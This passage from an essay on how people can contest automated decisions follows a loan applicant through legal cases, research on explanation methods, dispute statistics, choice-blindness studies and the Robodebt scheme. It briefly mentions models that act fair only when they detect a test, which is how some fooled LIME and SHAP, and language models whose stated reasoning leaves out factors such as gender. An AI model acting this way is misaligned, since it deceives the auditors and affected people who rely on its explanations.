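These cases concern public bodies, so they would apply to a benefits agency but not to Ana's lender. If they did apply to the lender, a court would probably distinguish between the things it might produce once she complained:

| What the lender produces | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| A rerun of the saved formula on her recorded figures | Acceptable, because it clarifies the original ground by repeating the same calculation |
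| An attribution comparing her with a group chosen after she complained | Doubtful, because the lender decided which factor to emphasise once it had a dispute to win |
| A language model's new argument that she is a poor risk | A new ground, unless someone relied on that argument when refusing her |
| Evidence of a missed payment that the formula never considered | A new ground, which would require a new decision |

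The table suggests that a late explanation is a problem when it gives a reason nobody held at the time, not simply because it is late. A counterfactual calculated a year later can still be true of the original formula, as long as the lender kept the right version. A program that can write a plausible defence of any refusal makes reasons that nobody held very easy to produce, whereas the official in *Ermakov* at least had to swear that his was genuine.

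Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposal, in which a second model writes an argument for the first one's recommendation, could survive *Chenery* if an official read the argument and adopted it before deciding. The argument would then be the agency's stated ground, even if it had nothing to do with how the first model worked. *Chenery* does much more to hold agencies to their stated reasons than to ensure that those reasons are the real ones. American courts rarely investigate what officials were really thinking. They did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the government said it wanted a citizenship question in the census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question before that reason came up, and the Supreme Court rejected the explanation as contrived. People challenging an official's software would need comparable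 evidence, such as decisions that change when only an applicant's race changes.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling protects people in the opposite way. It requires a company to report the procedure it actually applied, but doesn't make the company stand by that procedure in later cases. A lender could meet both requirements by recording its reason when it makes a decision. If the lender wrote in Ana's file that it refused her because of a recorded debt of €12,000, it could not credibly change the reason to her short time in the job after she produced the letter about the repaid loan.

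## Can affected people use these outputs to overturn a decision?

To get her loan, Ana has to persuade the lender that its refusal was wrong, which can mean more than one thing. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose Ana's lender wants to lend to people who will repay, accepts anyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and chose its formula and pass mark to pick out those people. There are then three decisions to compare:

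| Decision | Rule | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Approve if y = 1 | Unknown when she applies |
| Epistemically correct | Approve if p(x) > τ | Approve, if the formula is accurate |
| Actual | Approve if p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse |

Here y is 1 if Ana would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Her true figures are x, and p(x) is the real chance that someone with those figures repays. The lender has only x̃, the figures in its file, and p̂, its model's estimate of that chance. The threshold τ is 90%.

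The decision to refuse Ana a loan is epistemically incorrect because her true figures support approval. It would still be epistemically incorrect if she later lost her job and would have defaulted. Nobody will learn whether it was also normatively incorrect, because she never got a loan to repay.

Both standards come from the lender, which helps applicants in practice because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can't easily reject its own standard. But an applicant who argues that the standard itself is unfair, for example to people on short contracts, needs a different argument.

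### Mistakes somewhere nearby

The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested that people could detect a model's mistakes by comparing an explanation with their own sense of how such decisions should work. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that this can reveal mistakes, but argue that it rarely shows who was affected by them.

In one example from a German credit dataset, a model rejected an applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved one for 1,382. Most people expect nearly identical requests to get the same decision, and wouldn't expect a larger one to do better. The counterfactual therefore reveals a mistake, but it could be the approval of the larger request.

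In a simplified version of their proof, a lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%. For people whose true chance is below 50%, its model wrongly gives double the true figure. Someone with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40%, and the lender correctly refuses. The counterfactual is a similar person with a 26% chance, who gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The lender should have refused the second person too, so this error doesn't help the first person overturn the refusal.

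LIME provides even weaker evidence. Above 50%, the same model's estimates fall as the true chance rises, so someone with a 60% chance gets an estimate of 80%, and someone with a 65% chance gets 70%. LIME would accurately show that the model has this relationship backwards, even though both people qualify and get their loans.

Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds a short list of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar people. An anchor may conflict with a sound rule, such as one that approves anyone with large savings. But in their counterexample, the person doesn't meet the rule's condition, so the rule doesn't apply to them. If Ana met a condition that was enough for approval, the refusal would be wrong, but she could argue that without the anchor.

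### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence warrant reversing a decision. One is a wrong input value, if correcting it would change the result. Ana has a letter confirming that she repaid the loan, and with the correct debt, the formula gives her 11. To reject this argument, the lender would have to question the formula it relies on.

Ana's case also shows that their criticism of explanations is too broad. She knows what she really owes, so a counterfactual that gave both her recorded debt and the debt level that would have got her the loan would show her that the file is wrong and that the error is probably why she was refused. She wouldn't need any intuition about how the lender should treat similar people. With a complicated model, the lender would have to rerun the decision with her real debt of €8,000 to be sure, because less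 debt might not always improve her chances.

The counterexamples all assume that the recorded figures are correct, so they don't cover this situation. They show that explanations are often insufficient, but they don't rule out an explanation exposing a decisive error. In practice, though, the lender could just as truthfully tell Ana about her years in the job instead.

Disagreement among equally accurate models is another kind of evidence. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about some applicants. Suppose that Ana does owe €12,000, and that 70 of 100 equally accurate models would refuse her while 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one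 at random had at least a 30% chance of picking a model that was wrong about her.

If 30 of the 100 models would approve Ana, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that this refusal is wrong. The lender refused her, so its model is one of the other 70, and they may all be right. Disagreement between models seems to me a good reason for a person to look at the application, especially when the split is nearly even, but a weak reason to reverse the decision without looking. Comparing models also wouldn't expose the false debt that is Ana's actual problem, because all 100 could use it and agree to refuse her.

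The remaining kind, overruling evidence, concerns relevant facts that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts or the document's version history. Ana might have a relative willing to guarantee the loan, but the formula has no input for a guarantor. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that more information never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if the decision-maker uses it perfectly.

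Lenders rarely have a model that can use every fact an applicant might raise. Ana would have to explain why the guarantee makes repayment likely enough, and a loan officer would have to judge her argument, neither of which a post-hoc explanation or audit log can do for them. Freiesleben and colleagues also assume that both sides want accurate decisions, and they leave open who should provide the evidence or mediate when that assumption fails.

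### Access to evidence in 168 disputes

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined how much access to evidence affected the outcomes of 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Full access meant the people challenging the system had its inputs, its outputs and either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access usually meant they had outputs or could infer a pattern from them. A case succeeded if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

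| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, 101 of 109 with access succeeded, compared with 1 of 11 without it. The one success without access involved a California system for detecting benefit fraud, which the state reversed under political pressure. Stewart's figures are not entirely consistent, since other totals give 13 resolved cases without access and the list of cases contains 14, but only one succeeded on any count.

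Explanations made little difference once people had evidence. Cases with access succeeded 94% of the time whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access failed. Four cases are too few to prove much, though the result fits Ana's position if she learns that debt counted against her but can't see the figure.

Stewart coded every case alone. When Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later, the access ratings matched 94% of the time and the outcome ratings 96%. This shows that Stewart applied the rules consistently, but not that another coder would agree.

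One of the rules for recording access also biases the result toward a link between access and winning. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the people bringing the case could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. People with specific claims probably had stronger cases, so they would have tended to win more often whatever evidence they had.

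Stewart warns about several other selection effects. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, people may drop a case when the evidence shows no wrongdoing, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim looks sound. Organisations may also settle because disclosure would embarrass them. The merits of a case could therefore explain both why people got access and why they succeeded. We can't tell from the figures how many of the failed cases would have succeeded with better evidence.

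Many of the successes were fines, settlements or changes of policy rather than reversals, and these may do nothing for a particular applicant. Some disputes also appear more than once, including the Horizon litigation, which counts as two successes.

Six of the eight cases that failed despite "full access" were against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' content, and uses them to argue that evidence isn't enough when the law protects the defendant. The general point is sound, but "full access" is an odd description of some of these cases. Courts dismissed *Force v. Facebook*, for example, before the plaintiffs could demand the company's internal documents.

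### Three disputes

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, so he couldn't find out how COMPAS had weighted the information about him.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the facts behind them, many of which came from public records or his own answers. It allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if they received written warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine a sentence. Stewart lists Loomis as having no access to evidence, but "partial" might be more accurate because he had his scores.

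The court's reasoning would suit Ana, whose problem is a false fact, much better than it suited Loomis, who wanted to question the method. Even proving an error in the score might not have changed Loomis's sentence, because the sentencing judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

Teachers in Houston were more successful. Their school district used scores from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and relied on those scores when deciding whom to dismiss. SAS kept its software secret, and teachers couldn't reproduce their scores. The district wouldn't promptly correct an error in one teacher's score because doing so required rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could change other teachers' scores too.

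In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to use at all. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify. The teachers won this protection without showing that any particular score was wrong, which would have been almost impossible because the scoring was secret.

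In the third dispute, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola sued in Amsterdam under the GDPR. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. In 2021 a lower court accepted that Uber's staff had made those decisions, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic in most of the cases before it. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, and Ola to explain its automated assessments, including a score for the likelihood of fraud.

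These orders gave the drivers information to use in a challenge but didn't reopen their accounts. Later in 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay penalties because it hadn't fully complied. Stewart counts this litigation as four successes, but after a long fight for information, a driver who wanted to work again still had to start a separate challenge.

### What user studies have measured

Court cases involve unusually determined people, so they don't show whether explanations help ordinary applicants spot errors, decide to appeal and win, and surprisingly little research addresses this. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny et al., 2021) reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals and found that researchers had tested only 21% of them on users. Only seven had user studies that compared the method with another one. Most of the other user studies compared an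 explanation with no explanation, which can't show which kind works best.

Developers' assumptions about what people want can also be wrong. Counterfactual methods usually minimise the number of changes, but Keane and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred explanations with two or three changes to explanations with one.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a situation closer to Ana's. They asked 267 people to judge a bank's refusal of a loan to a fictional applicant, Kim. The 24 versions of the story varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a human checked uncertain decisions, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Kim also had either no right of appeal, a right to submit more information, or a right to a new decision by a human.

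The explanation combined counterfactuals with a number for each factor's influence. It made the information Kim received seem fairer, and the right to appeal made the process seem fairer. Both effects were fairly large. The explanation accounted for 22% of the variation in information ratings left unexplained by the other factors, and the right to appeal accounted for 14% of that in process ratings. Human checks had no detectable effect, and adding an explanation didn't make appeals seem any fairer.

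The right to appeal improved participants' ratings of whether Kim had a voice in the process, but they still tended to think that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could appeal by submitting more information, and −0.65 when a human would decide again on appeal.

However, participants were judging how fair the process felt. The story contained no error for them to find, and nobody had to write an appeal or persuade a reviewer. A lender could adopt the best-rated version, get higher ratings from applicants and reverse no more wrong decisions than before. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises most earlier studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. She argues that people who want to contest a decision also need to know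 why an organisation built and adopted the system.

More recent studies also look at perceptions and preferences. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) study how different arrangements of human and automated decision-makers affect perceived fairness. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) examines how much applicants value human involvement, appeals, the chance to opt out of AI and independent bias audits. Its hypothesis is that they value audits least, because an audit doesn't get their own application reviewed again. Such preferences are useful for designing a procedure, but they don't show whether it corrects mistakes.

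*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tests the people making decisions rather than the people affected by them. Its non-expert participants granted or denied parole with an AI recommendation and a chart showing the AI's overall bias. If such charts make reviewers more sceptical of biased advice, they could help applicants who never see them.

Experiments by Hong and Roth and by Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that explanations can also inspire misplaced confidence. Ana's problem would be simple to test directly. Researchers could give people their own financial records, put a false debt in some of the lender's files, and vary what the refusal letter says. They could count how many people notice the error, how many appeal, how many succeed, and how many appeal when nothing is wrong.

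### Letting people test the system

If the problem is that the lender chooses the explanation, applicants could be allowed to ask their own questions. Stewart proposes a right to "counterfactual interrogation". Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could ask to submit altered versions of their application to the model that decided it and see the resulting scores. If the organisation hadn't kept that version of the model, the law would presume in the person's favour.

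In Stewart's example, an employer's software rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scores 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Changing her name to Michael Gordon instead raises it to 0.58. The employer would then have to justify these differences. The results would give her grounds for an appeal but wouldn't automatically reverse the rejection.

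Ana would need only one query. She would enter a debt of €8,000 and get a score of 11. Maria's changed result shows that the model responds to something that arguably shouldn't matter. Debt, however, should matter to a lender, and almost any rejected applicant could get approved by entering a low enough figure. Ana's query is useful because she also has a letter proving the lower figure is true.

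Huang and Grote point out that people may not know what to ask. They compare this to a patient with headaches who knows every detail of their life but not which detail a doctor would find relevant. Behm might never have thought to test the effect of his personality score. Huang and Grote recommend caseworkers, and a summary of the features that usually matter most could also narrow the search. If queries were limited, people would also have to choose between testing their strongest suspicion thoroughly and checking many possibilities once.

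Stewart suggests a limit of 50 queries per decision to stop people from copying the model. Standard tests for characteristics such as race, sex and age would use 10 to 15 of those queries. Stewart estimates that 50 queries would explore less than 1% of the possibilities for a typical system with 10 to 50 features.

That protects a complicated model much better than a simple one. Ana knows that her recorded figures score 7. She tests three changes separately and finds that €1,000 more income raises the score to 7.5, one more year in her job raises it to 9, and €1,000 less debt raises it to 8. If she guesses that the formula is linear, she can work out the whole formula from those three results and her original score. For a linear model with 50 features, 50 queries and the original score would be enough. Applicants could also pool their results, which is why Stewart wants organisations to watch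 for coordinated patterns.

The lender could reveal less by answering only "approve" or "refuse". That would be enough for Ana, but Maria would no longer see that changing her name raised her score from 0.42 to 0.58, because both scores lead to rejection. Limits that protect the model or other people's data can therefore hide some of the evidence an applicant needs. Huang and Grote think the right balance depends on how much is at stake.

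Applicants might also use what they learn to cheat. Someone who discovers that 3.5 years in a job would be enough could exaggerate their employment history. Lenders can check such claims, and Stewart notes that civil rights groups have tested landlords for discrimination since 1968 without the system breaking down, though those testers were looking for unequal treatment, not trying to qualify for a flat. Huang and Grote add that better-off people are usually more able to adjust their applications to suit a model, which could increase inequality.

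Organisations could also cheat by making a model behave fairly whenever it detects a test, as car makers did with emissions. The models that fooled LIME and SHAP worked in much the same way. Stewart proposes surprise inspections, logs that show whether the system handles tests differently, and penalties. Cryptographic commitments like those Kroll and colleagues describe could also show that the organisation used the same formula for the real application and the test.

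Stewart expects the cost to be manageable because few people would use the right. Americans file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, equivalent to roughly 4% of people who use credit, and Stewart estimates that each costs $5 to $10 to handle. Helping someone investigate possible discrimination would presumably cost far more than checking a disputed debt. Stewart accepts that many people would need professional help and suggests publicly funding it, as well as providing automatic tests and plain-language reports.

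Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge similar costs, but argue that if an organisation can't support people who challenge its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. For errors like Ana's, checking the file with her and rerunning the formula once would take little work. Allowing more queries and providing a caseworker to help with them would be more worthwhile for people like Maria, who suspect the model itself and don't yet know what they are looking for.

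## Are human reason-givers any better?

A loan officer may also give Ana a false reason for the lender's refusal, and may believe it. If people are as unreliable about their reasons as software is, a lender could argue that applicants lose little when a program explains the decision instead.

### What people say about their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reported some of the best-known evidence that people misstate their reasons. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

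Another of their experiments is closer to a loan interview. Students watched a teacher answer questions either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version rated them as irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected their ratings, and said that these traits had made them like him less. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant might find her business plan unconvincing, then sincerely cite it as the reason for refusing her.

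Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they mostly judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, without observing what did. For example, students who read a passage from a John Updike novel said that a description of a baby's messy crib had increased the passage's emotional impact. Removing the description made no detectable difference to that impact. Students who read the passage without the description predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group reported. Both groups seemed to be applying the same theory about what moves readers.

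People can still be right about why they made a decision when the true cause is noticeable and plausible. A loan officer can therefore probably report the effect of an applicant's debt more accurately than the effect of her accent. Language models have a similar weakness, since their written reasoning often mentions finances and omits religion or gender.

These experiments have limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and something else may have influenced them more than position did. According to a summary on PhilArchive, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the statistical tests were inappropriate and that no evidence could refute the claim as stated. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.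 On this view, a shopper could know how she compared the stockings without knowing that their order affected her. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it wouldn't satisfy a rejected applicant who suspects such a hidden influence.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

The stocking experiment shows a pattern across a group, but not which shoppers were wrong about themselves. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that could identify individuals who were wrong. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

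In 354 trials where the face a person had chosen was swapped for another, people noticed at once in only 46, or 13%. Including those who reported the swap later, at most 26% were detected. Raters found people's explanations for the substituted faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had chosen. Some explanations cited features that only the substituted face had.

Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness, and other researchers have found it in other settings. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants detected 18.9% of switches immediately, but 60.9% at some point.

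That difference may mean that people notice a swap and don't mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people choosing between colour photographs on a computer. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened, but could identify 84% after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures they didn't mention. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

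The result was weaker for faces, which the original study had used. In a second experiment, 23 participants could later identify only 29% of the swapped faces they hadn't mentioned, compared with 83% of the photographs. Silent detection may therefore explain only part of the original result.

Grassi and colleagues' findings suggest that people are less ignorant of their own choices than they had seemed, but no more reliable when they give reasons. Eight of the ten participants who never objected said that they had given reasons for choosing the wrong pictures. An employee explaining a decision made by a manager or a computer has much stronger motives to play along than those participants had.

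### When people know what mattered

More recent work suggests that people have considerably more insight into their own choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then asked the person to report the weights. The average correlation between estimated and reported weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes. For choices between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

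People might have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making, as an outsider who saw those choices could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people who made the choices probably knew something the observers didn't.

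*Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range for people in earlier research. GPT-4o exceeded that range after Plunkett and colleagues gave it extra training, so people have no clear advantage over a specially trained model at this task.

The conditions also favoured accuracy. Participants saw every attribute on the screen, knew to pay attention to how they chose, and reported their weights soon afterwards. About half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 with those participants excluded. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. A loan officer who decides from a short form and writes down the reasons immediately works in similar conditions. An officer who also meets the applicant may respond to many things that aren't on the form.

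### The double-standard argument

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues used the evidence about human self-knowledge to criticise regulators' demands on software. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. People justify actions by citing beliefs and aims, without describing what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of the same kind should be enough for software.

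*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) illustrates the point with a hiring committee. The committee might tell a candidate that her references were unconvincing, but it would never report its members' neural activity.

Psychologists have found one reason why people trust human explanations more. In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked people to rate how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a decision, then to explain the process and rate their understanding again. Ratings fell more for human decision-makers, which suggests that participants had overestimated their understanding of humans more. The researchers think people assume that others decide much as they would. Ana might accept "we weren't comfortable with your finances" from a loan officer because she can imagine thinking it, although it gives her nothing she could check.

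The double-standard argument is persuasive against demanding an account of every calculation in a model, which Ana doesn't need. But people's bad explanations are a weak reason to accept bad explanations from software, because one could just as well ask more of both. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* takes roughly this approach. It bases the demand for transparency on the threat that opaque decisions pose to a person's autonomy, and that threat is the same whether a human or a machine decides.

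### Reasons to ask more of software

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill disputes only the second. Human thinking is opaque, but it has changed little over a long time and is similar from person to person, so we know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems differ in their goals and training data, change quickly, and may fail in ways nobody anticipates.

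Hill's most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and that plausible explanations will conceal them. A loan applicant might suspect that a loan officer disliked her accent, but she would be unlikely to suspect that a model had lowered her score because of the file format of her payslip.

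However, Hill overstates how uniform people are. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. Ana's three-term formula is also far more predictable than any underwriter. Hill's argument therefore justifies a higher standard for complex or unfamiliar models, but not for every program that makes decisions.

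Other philosophers defend a higher standard for cases where a technical fault affects the result. "The lender believed she had too much debt" would explain the decision to refuse Ana in the way we explain a person's choice. But someone would have to examine how the lender's system handles credit records to learn why it still counted a loan she had repaid. Inspecting software this closely is also more acceptable than inspecting an employee, who has a right to privacy.

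Stewart adds that a lawyer can cross-examine a human decision-maker but not an algorithm, so people need to be able to test the algorithm. An exact score makes such tests unusually informative. A tester can lower the debt in one loan file by €4,000 and see how much the score changes, but can't rerun a loan officer's original decision with the same change.

Another objection, from Jocelyn Maclure, is that human officials don't reason alone, and legal norms and social checks can correct for their individual limitations. For example, a judge who is mistaken about his own motives still has to write an opinion that a higher court can overturn. This is a good reply to anyone who compares a model with an isolated person in a psychology experiment. But a lender could subject its software to audits and appeals too, so Maclure's point is a better argument for building such institutions than for preferring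 human decisions.

### Living up to a stated reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the premise that Hill does not challenge. Suppose a recruiter tells an applicant that she rejected him for lack of experience. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, her colleagues are likely to criticise her, so she tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Even if that reason was false when she gave it, it becomes one of the real causes of those decisions. Schauer argued that giving a reason creates a commitment, and Peters adds the psychological claim that people often keep it.

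A separate explanation program has no such effect on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity and an explanation program that attributes those predictions to age. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the data, the explanation will often seem to work. But it will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, because the explanation program can't make the model start using age.

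Peters cites follow-up experiments on choice blindness in which people who chose between the same faces again kept picking the one they had been tricked into defending. In a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues, many participants accepted false feedback about their political views, and the resulting change in their views could last a week, especially if they had given reasons for the false position. But *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study in Singapore, found that altered preferences for faces lasted only minutes. The effect seems real, but how long it lasts is uncertain.

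Peters also argues that stated reasons must be fairly reliable because people seldom accuse one another of inconsistency. This is weak evidence in lending, where applicants rarely see how other applications were decided. Peters expects people to act in line with their stated reasons most where others check whether they do, as in medicine and the courts. A lender could create similar pressure by having its officers review one another's reasons.

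Even when it works, this mechanism mostly benefits later applicants. An officer who invents a reason for refusing Ana and then applies it to everyone has become more predictable, but Ana still has no loan. The invented reason may also be a bad rule. Peters accepts that a commitment can't change the past and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones.

The contrast with software has narrowed since Peters wrote. Pres, Ruis and colleagues have trained a language model to behave as it describes itself, which provides some of the missing feedback. But a company has to decide to run that training, whereas an officer's colleagues can hold her to her word without any special arrangement.

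### Judging decisions by their results

Some critics would rely less on explanations. In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), the philosopher Elanor Taylor argues that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead. Karlan and Kugelberg also doubt that individual explanations are the right remedy.

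A lender could follow this approach by investigating a random sample of refusals and publishing how many were wrong. Such checks protect people who never complain. The evidence on human self-knowledge makes the checks more attractive, because they don't depend on anyone's account of their own reasons.

An audit of 1,000 refusals that found 20 false credit records would help Ana directly only if her case was in the sample, though it might persuade the lender to correct its files before her next application. Somebody also has to choose which outcomes to measure, and an applicant who thinks that choice is unfair needs the lender's reasons for it.

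### Reviewers who follow the software

Many governments try to combine the strengths of people and software by having an official oversee automated decisions. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some let officials overrule the software, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. People often defer to an algorithm's poor advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they frequently make the decision worse.

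Green concludes that the policies can make a faulty system look legitimate and shift the blame for its mistakes onto frontline staff. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency adopted the system.

Later experiments support some of these concerns. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor.

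It also matters when a reviewer sees the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty. Incorrect advice from a supposed AI system made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. A lender could cheaply reduce this problem by having the reviewer read Ana's letter and file before seeing her score.

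People defer to human advisers too, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants didn't follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert.

Judges can also defer to other officials. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* examined bail decisions in two courts and found that a simple rule predicted them better than a model based on due process. The judges largely followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. A defendant in such a court could deal only with humans, none of whom had considered the case afresh.

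### Robodebt

The Australian income-averaging system that Vredenburgh discusses became known as Robodebt. Its arithmetic was simple, but people struggled to get its mistakes corrected. The benefits agency, Centrelink, based payments on income in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, it compared the income people had reported with their yearly income from the tax office. If the two didn't match and a person couldn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system could use a fortnightly average of the yearly income instead.

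Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so she appears to have concealed A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. The agency would tell her that it had overpaid her and that she owed it money.

Before Robodebt, staff sometimes used averages, but they also investigated discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers. Robodebt made recipients find the evidence, often for jobs they had left years earlier. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

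People had trouble reaching someone they could talk to. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the early letters left out the scheme's helpline number, and that staff needed better training and information about the system. Managers told service centre staff to send people back to the website. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who understood what was going wrong, warned senior officials about false debts, but she couldn't stop the scheme.

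Terry Carney had more power as a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals. He ruled in several cases in 2017 that an average couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it went on using averages for other people. It didn't concede in a court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019. In 2020 it announced it would repay A$721 million for about 470,000 debts. A royal commission later condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal.

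Knowing the method helped people who still had their payslips, but others needed an official who could reject the average as evidence. The kind of audit the philosopher Taylor recommends would probably have exposed the fault early, because checking even a few dozen debts against real payslips would have found many errors. Individual appeals were a poor way to stop the scheme because the agency could cancel one person's debt and keep the rule that produced it.

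### Time, evidence and authority

Human review can therefore mean very different things. Ana might speak to any of these people at the lender:

| Employee | Time and evidence | Authority | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre worker | Sees her score and a standard reason | Can't change the decision | Hears the refusal again |
| Employee 418 | Can open her file, but spends four seconds on it | Can withhold approval | Nobody finds the error |
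| Loan officer handling disputes | Reads her file and the letter about the repaid loan | Can correct the debt and rerun the formula | A score of 11 and a loan |
| Head of credit decisions | Sees her case and similar complaints | Can also change how the lender handles credit records | A loan, and a check of other applicants' files |

If the call-centre worker can only read from the screen, a chatbot could do the same job, even if the worker is kind and articulate and Ana prefers the call to an automated letter. The chatbot might do it better if it could show Ana the recorded loans.

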